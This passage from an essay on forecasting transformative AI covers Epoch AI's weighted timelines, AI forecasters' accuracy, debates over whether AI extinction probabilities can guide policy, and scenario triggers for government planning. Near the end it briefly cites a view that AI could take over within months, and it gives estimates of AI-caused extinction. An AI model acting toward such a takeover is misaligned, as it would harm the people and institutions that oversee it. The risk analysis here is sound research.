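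The later trial was a doctoral dissertation, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, 2020), which tried out a survey, interviews, bibliometric analysis, the Delphi method and two new mapping techniques as parts of the framework. Gruetzemacher believed it was the first demonstration of a holistic framework in any field, and two of the techniques produced forecasts. The trial shows that a determined researcher can carry out the procedure, but not that the forecasts are more accurate than a survey's.

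Gruetzemacher describes a 2009 workshop that tried to draw a roadmap to human-level AI. The organizers were disappointed that the participants never produced a straightforward path, although by 2019 AI had arguably completed at least half of the tasks they listed. The participants seem to have been better at naming milestones than at ordering them. This is a reason for caution about judgmental distillation mapping, which depends on the order.

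### Weights based on trust

Epoch AI's review of AI timelines combined forecasts without a record of past errors on which to base the weights. Staff members instead weighted five models by how likely each one's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate, and five judgment-based forecasts by how likely each forecaster was to be well calibrated on this problem. The review predates AI Impacts' 2023 survey, so its forecast dates are outdated, but anyone who combines timelines today faces the same choices.

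| Forecast | Average weight | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| **Models** | | **27%** |
| Cotra's biological anchors | 0.50 | 47% |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 11% |
| Timing of past economic revolutions | 0.16 | 8% |
| Counting the insights still needed | 0.03 | 8% |
| Simulating a human brain | 0.03 | 25% |
| **Judgments** | | **57%** |
| Samotsvety, a team of top forecasters | 0.40 | 60% |
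| Metaculus | 0.23 | 63% |
| Cotra's personal forecast, 2022 | 0.17 | 60% |
| Karnofsky | 0.12 | 44% |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 0.08 | 40% |

Epoch AI combined the models using a linear average, which gave a median of 2089. It combined the judgments using the geometric mean of odds, which gave a median of 2045.

The staff disagreed considerably about the models. Three staff members gave biological anchors weights of 0.42, 0.76 and 0.83. Applying each person's weights separately gives a 26%, 38% or 41% chance of transformative AI by 2050.

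Epoch AI warned that the pooling rule mattered even more than the weights. With the same weights, the weighted median of the five models' medians would be between 2052 and 2064, while their weighted average would be after 2100, because the insights model's median is later than the year 3000. The rule makes little difference to the judgment-based forecasts, which are closer together. A linear average of those also gives 57% by 2050.

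The two groups overlap as well. Cotra's model has half the weight among the models, and her personal forecast, which she derived from it, has 17% of the weight among the judgments. Karnofsky also drew on several of the models. Epoch AI sensibly kept the two totals apart, because averaging 2089 and 2045 would count Cotra's model at least twice.

The two answers are still 44 years apart. The judgments probably gave the earlier date because forecasters had watched recent AI progress, which several of the models leave out by design. Progress since then has been faster than Cotra assumed in her model, which favors the judgments, but transformative AI could still arrive late enough for the models to be right.

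### AI systems as forecasters

Since 2026, AI systems have been able to make the judgments themselves. A typical AI forecaster is a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that guides it through a long research process. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked one whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It consulted 212 sources and gave a 7% chance. The forecast took five minutes and cost $8.

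On ordinary questions, the best AI forecasters are now about as good as the best people. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters on Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. A year earlier they had led by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, and now thinks they are close. (He works with a company that sells AI forecasts.)

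Adding more bots made the team worse. According to Wilson, a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals. On short-range questions, selecting forecasters by their record can help far more than having a large crowd. The same would presumably be true for transformative AI, but no one has a record of forecasting it.

Nobody knows how good AI forecasters are at long-range questions, because none of their long-range forecasts has resolved. Good Judgment pointed out in early 2026 that the questions resolved so far on ForecastBench were mostly short-range ones with plenty of data. Researchers can't test long-range skill by having a current model forecast 2025 from the standpoint of 2010, because its training data includes accounts of what happened.

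Alexander put his question about colds to a second AI forecaster, which gave 8.8%, and to a human superforecaster, who gave 5–10%. The three forecasts are reassuringly consistent, but they could all be wrong for the same reasons, especially as AI forecasters tend to use similar underlying models and the same websites. The first AI wrote that halving colds would be extraordinarily hard "without transformative AI acceleration". Its answer therefore depends on an unstated forecast of transformative AI, as many forecasts for 2040 now do.

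Conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, are harder for AI. One example is how likely the economy is to grow by 15% a year if AI can do month-long research projects alone. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute found AI forecasters significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and expected gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump. The Institute is working on a better test.

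Even a perfect conditional forecast may not show a government what effect a policy would have. Consider a forecast of how likely transformative AI is by 2032 if countries agree to a pause. Countries are most likely to agree if AI is already advancing alarmingly fast, so the probability could be higher with a pause than without one, even if the pause itself causes delay. To isolate the pause's effect, a forecaster has to compare situations that are alike in every other relevant way. Ten yes-or-no background conditions produce 1,024 combinations. No human panel would forecast them all, but an AI could do it for about $8,200, at $8 per forecast.

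Alexander says at least one company already does something like this, though no studies show how well it works. Nobody can observe what would have happened in the real world without the pause, so the Forecasting Research Institute is testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on.

AI forecasters also seem to underestimate AI progress, as people do. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year, and it solved one in September. Some experts told Alexander that they see no special problem here, and one 5% event proves little. But human forecasters have made the same kind of error for years, and a model that learned forecasting partly from their writing may have learned the error too. If so, averaging its forecasts with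 theirs won't remove it.

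## Whether the uncertainty is too severe for probabilities

Some critics think governments should ignore the probabilities altogether instead of relying on better ways to combine forecasts. Their best-known argument is about the probability that AI will cause human extinction, and only part of it applies to forecasts of when AI will transform society.

### The case against probabilities of catastrophe

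Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a government that restricts people's freedom because of a forecast should be able to justify the forecast to them. If it banned the open release of AI models, for example, much of the burden would fall on companies and researchers who don't believe in the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor know of three ways to persuade a skeptic that a probability is right, and think none of them works for extinction from AI.

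Induction works for car insurance because an insurer has records of thousands of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by only 20%. For AI, people have proposed reference classes such as extinct animal species and the industrial revolution. Neither helps much in estimating how likely it is that anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

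Astronomers can deduce the risk from asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics lets them extrapolate to the rare large ones and estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI companies, governments and future machines will behave.

That leaves subjective judgment. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster said 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds during months of debate.

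A good track record can't settle who is right, because ordinary questions barely test how people handle very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. The second forecaster would overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet if the true probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take around a trillion questions for Brier scores to show reliably which forecaster is better.

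The number is that large because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the difference between them. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and about 80,000 questions would be enough. That is still far more than anyone will answer about AI, so the argument holds.

Plentiful data may not help either. Titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* uses a catalogue of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls follow a regular statistical pattern. Extending the pattern to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction in the next 50 years. But this goes seven orders of magnitude beyond the data, and a slight downward bend in the pattern would make the estimate a thousand times smaller.

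### What carries over to arrival dates

The problem with tiny probabilities matters much less for arrival dates. If one forecaster gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2035 and another gives it 10%, neither probability is tiny. If they disagreed just as much about ten unrelated milestones, the first would expect five to happen and the second would expect one, and the results would usually show who was closer.

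Narayanan and Kapoor accept this. They think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful for policy, and that a good record on past milestones is evidence of skill at predicting new ones. They worry more about what the milestones mean. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines would reach "intelligence parity" with humans before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number, but only because the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They doubted that exam results could show even whether AI would replace workers.

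Measured trends also reduce how far forecasters have to extrapolate. Ten years of work, or 20,000 hours, is about 740 times METR's 27-hour time horizon, while titotal's terrorism example extrapolates beyond its data by a factor of ten million. METR's trend could still change, but forecasters will see within a year or two whether it has.

However, no reference class or tested theory connects a time horizon to a transformed economy, and in the 2022 tournament there was no link between people's short-range accuracy and their long-range views. Survey medians can't make up for this, because a change of wording moves them by decades. The argument against probabilities is therefore weak for forecasting when AI will do a month of software work, but for forecasting when economic growth will be ten times faster, it is nearly as strong as it is for extinction.

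### Replies to the critics

One reply is that people who avoid numbers make the same judgments in vaguer language. In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Scott Alexander points out that "unlikely" could mean 5% or 25%, and that a space agency might plan very differently for each. He also argues that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not necessarily how much anyone knows. For example, you would give heads a 50% chance whether you knew a coin was fair or suspected it was biased in an unknown direction.

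Narayanan and Kapoor mostly agree that one-off events can have probabilities, but they think the existing estimates for AI catastrophe are too unreliable and poorly justified for governments to use. Yet they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who worked at Metaculus, asks how large that increase would be. Hickman thinks Narayanan and Kapoor have their own model of the future but haven't put numbers on it.

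The same is true of dates. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they see as the median outcome without giving any probabilities. In slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". A reader can't tell whether that forecast leaves a 2% or a 30% chance of transformation by 2035.

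Stating numbers also makes mistakes easier to find, as one of Hickman's own examples shows. She imagines someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and sees a 1% chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. If the attack happened, this person would raise the estimate to one in a thousand. But a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already comes to one in 100,000, ten times the original figure. Nobody could have caught this inconsistency if the person had called the risk "negligible" and the attack "unlikely".

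Numerical forecasts can also be scored against what happens. On Metaculus, the combined forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on February 11, 2022, two days after Al Jazeera ran an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on February 24. Being able to score forecasts is a good reason to use numbers for wars and AI milestones, but the objection about extinction remains, because nobody would be alive to score the forecast if it happened.

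Forecasting smaller disasters is a partial answer, because people will be able to score those forecasts. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a new project, involving Tetlock, in which AI systems estimate the chance that AI will cause losses ranging from a thousand lives to a tenth of humanity. The systems put the chance of the largest loss at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050, but a good record on thousand-death accidents would be only weak evidence that those figures are right.

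Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, has more sympathy for Narayanan and Kapoor than most people who share her fears about AI do. She compares science to a court that excludes rumors even when they are informative, and she worries that governments with looser standards would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI well. But she objects that science may be too slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, about eighty years before scientists came close to a consensus. When METR tried to repeat an experiment on whether AI speeds up programmers, the design failed because participants no longer wanted to risk having to work without AI.

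The replies refute the idea that forecasters should keep quiet. They are weaker support for a government acting on a particular number, because stating a guess clearly doesn't make it more reliable.

### A die with three hidden faces

A middle position is to keep the numbers but to separate evidence from ignorance. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes this in a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.)

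Imagine a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces. One has a star and two are blank. Before you roll it, someone might ask three questions about the star:

- How strongly does the evidence support a star? You know of one face in six, so your *belief* is 1/6.
- How likely is a star? One of the three faces you have seen has one, so a reasonable *probability* is 1/3.
- How far could a star still be possible? Only two faces are definitely blank, so the *plausibility* is 4/6.

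The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 exists only because some of the die's faces are hidden. If you could see every face, all three answers would be the same number.

Lohn writes this as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). For the die they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Then:

belief = C, plausibility = C + I, and probability = C / (C + N)

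The formula for probability leaves ignorance out, which amounts to assuming that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones. Someone who thought each hidden face was equally likely to be starred or blank would get 1/6 plus half of 3/6, or 5/12. Either assumption is defensible for a die with half its faces showing. With AI, where most is unknown, the choice between them can determine the answer. In one of Lohn's examples, an expert has a C of 0.001, an N of 0.003 and an I of 0.996. The formula gives a 25% chance of catastrophe, while splitting the ignorance evenly gives almost 50%.

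### One probability, several states of knowledge

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that everyone will die because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. By Lohn's formula, that number is consistent with any state of knowledge in which C and N are equal.

| C | N | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
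|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1% | 99% | 50% |

In the top row, the expert knows everything relevant and the outcome is a coin toss, so more research wouldn't change the odds. In the bottom row, the expert has almost no evidence either way, and a year of research could change the odds completely. A minister who hears only "50%" can't tell which case applies. Lohn suggests also asking how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

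The answers might also show where forecasters disagree. In one study, a group of skeptics put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.1%, and a group of worried participants put it at 25%. Both groups could have had a belief of 0.05% if the skeptics also had strong evidence against extinction and the worried group had hardly any. Their disagreement would then be about the evidence against extinction. Lohn thinks the two groups' beliefs probably did differ, but nobody asked either group what its belief was.

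This method also has weaknesses. Its results can vary widely depending on how an analyst combines experts' judgments and what is assumed about their remaining belief. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another, working independently, is 20% certain. If both assign the rest to ignorance, their combined belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If both are instead certain of no catastrophe with the rest, one common rule gives a combined belief of 0.15 × 0.20, or 3%. That rule treats the conflict between them as ignorance, so the plausibility is 32%. Another common rule removes the conflict and gives 4.2% for both belief and plausibility. Lohn acknowledges that this variation is an important shortcoming, and that experts have had more practice at estimating probabilities.

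### What a range costs

A forecaster could more simply give a range of probabilities. For the die, the hidden faces could hold anywhere from zero to three stars, so the probability of rolling a star lies between 1/6 and 4/6, which are also the belief and plausibility. The two methods don't always give the same numbers. In the example of the two experts, a rule for handling conflict produces a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%, and it would do so even if neither expert thinks the probability could be as low as 3% or as high as 32%.

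Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a $5 billion loss. It is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 20%. A minister given a single estimate of 25% would buy it, perhaps without realizing how little supports that estimate. A range of 5% to 60% would make the uncertainty clear, but the minister would then need a further rule for choosing, because the range includes values on both sides of 20%.

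Planning for the top of the range would justify almost any precaution, because an expert who knows very little will find almost anything plausible. Belief starts near zero, so waiting for strong evidence would justify almost no precautions. The minister can learn a little more from belief and plausibility than from a bare range, since they show whether research could narrow the gap, but they don't determine what to do in the meantime.

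Ignorance can also distort probability estimates. Titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that the Yellowstone supervolcano won't erupt in the next 50 years. He puts the chance at 5%, but the best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. A wide range built from many such answers would overstate the danger.

A range of probabilities is enough to guide a decision when the whole range falls on one side of the decision's threshold. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive would justify urgent research and precautions. Everyone whose range starts above 1% can agree that these are justified without settling on a number. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that nobody can reliably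 tell 1% from 0.01%. That is a reasonable objection to estimates of extinction risk, but few forecasters put the chance of transformative AI within a decade anywhere near 0.01%.

### Scenarios and triggers

Forecasters can also answer the wrong question accurately. Harford retells a story about a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The planners gave little thought to whether customers would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles, which mattered far more to the company.

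Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use AI forecasts to structure scenarios rather than to plan around a single date. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because such a war is plausible and would have grave consequences. Governments could prepare for an early arrival of AGI in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much slower change, but in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they also prefer preparation to "the false comfort of prediction".

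The RAND team also recommends triggers, observable events that would make planners reconsider their assumptions. Examples include AI completing several-week software projects without help and AI automating more than half of AI research. The team warns against making the response automatic, because AI has already passed professional exams and many other supposed thresholds without much change in policy, and people tend to dispute what a threshold means once AI crosses it.

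A trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. Going from METR's 27 hours to 80 hours, or two weeks of work, takes about 1.6 doublings. AI would get there around May 2027 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, and around October if each takes seven. Reliable work on real projects would come later. According to Sarma and colleagues, expanding unemployment insurance and retraining takes years of legislative and administrative work, so a government that waited for this trigger before starting could easily be too late.

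Triggers should also work in the other direction. Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, proposed that people worried about AI seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 feels basically the same as mid-2025. The idea is good, but the trigger is poor, as Valentine partly admits, because people could disagree about whether anything has changed. A measured time horizon or growth rate would be harder to dispute.

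### Two decisions

A government has to consider a very wide range of dates. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, while many others remain skeptical. Some decisions are the same under all of these views.

Suppose a government is deciding at the start of 2027 whether to set up an office that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The office would cost $50 million a year and take two years to become useful. From 2029, it would prevent $80 million of damage a year before transformative AI arrives and $1 billion a year afterward. The government is also considering a $10 billion program to protect data centers from foreign spies. The protection would last from 2028 through 2032, after which companies will have replaced the equipment.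 The program would prevent $30 billion of damage if transformative AI arrives in those years and nothing otherwise. The table shows the net benefit of each option through 2046, without discounting later years.

| Transformative AI arrives | Testing office | Data center protection |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2028 | +$17.0 billion | +$20 billion |
| Start of 2040 | +$6.9 billion | −$10 billion |
| Not by the end of 2046 | +$0.4 billion | −$10 billion |

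The testing office is worthwhile whatever the date, so the government can open it without deciding which forecaster to believe. This is true only if the office is also useful with ordinary AI. If it prevented only $30 million of damage a year before transformative AI, it would lose money in the bottom row. Sarma and colleagues also list the ability to evaluate AI systems as an investment that pays off on any timeline. But they note that people can defend almost any precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe, and that money spent on speculative dangers isn't available for present ones.

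The data center program pays only if the chance of arrival between 2028 and 2032 is above one third. The expected benefit is $15 billion at a probability of 50%, which justifies the program, but $3 billion at 10%, which doesn't. A range of 10% to 50% therefore doesn't settle whether to go ahead, and neither does the statement that an early arrival is plausible.

The government also has to choose the right event to forecast. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will affect jobs slowly because firms have to reorganize around it, but an attacker doesn't have to wait for that. Spies could steal a powerful model long before it changed the economy. A government that timed its security measures to economic transformation would then act too late, even if its forecast were correct.

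The government may be able to wait. If the protection takes one year to install and a trigger would give two years' warning, the government can wait for the trigger before spending its $10 billion. If installation takes four years, the warning would come too late, so the government has to decide now, using someone's probability estimate.
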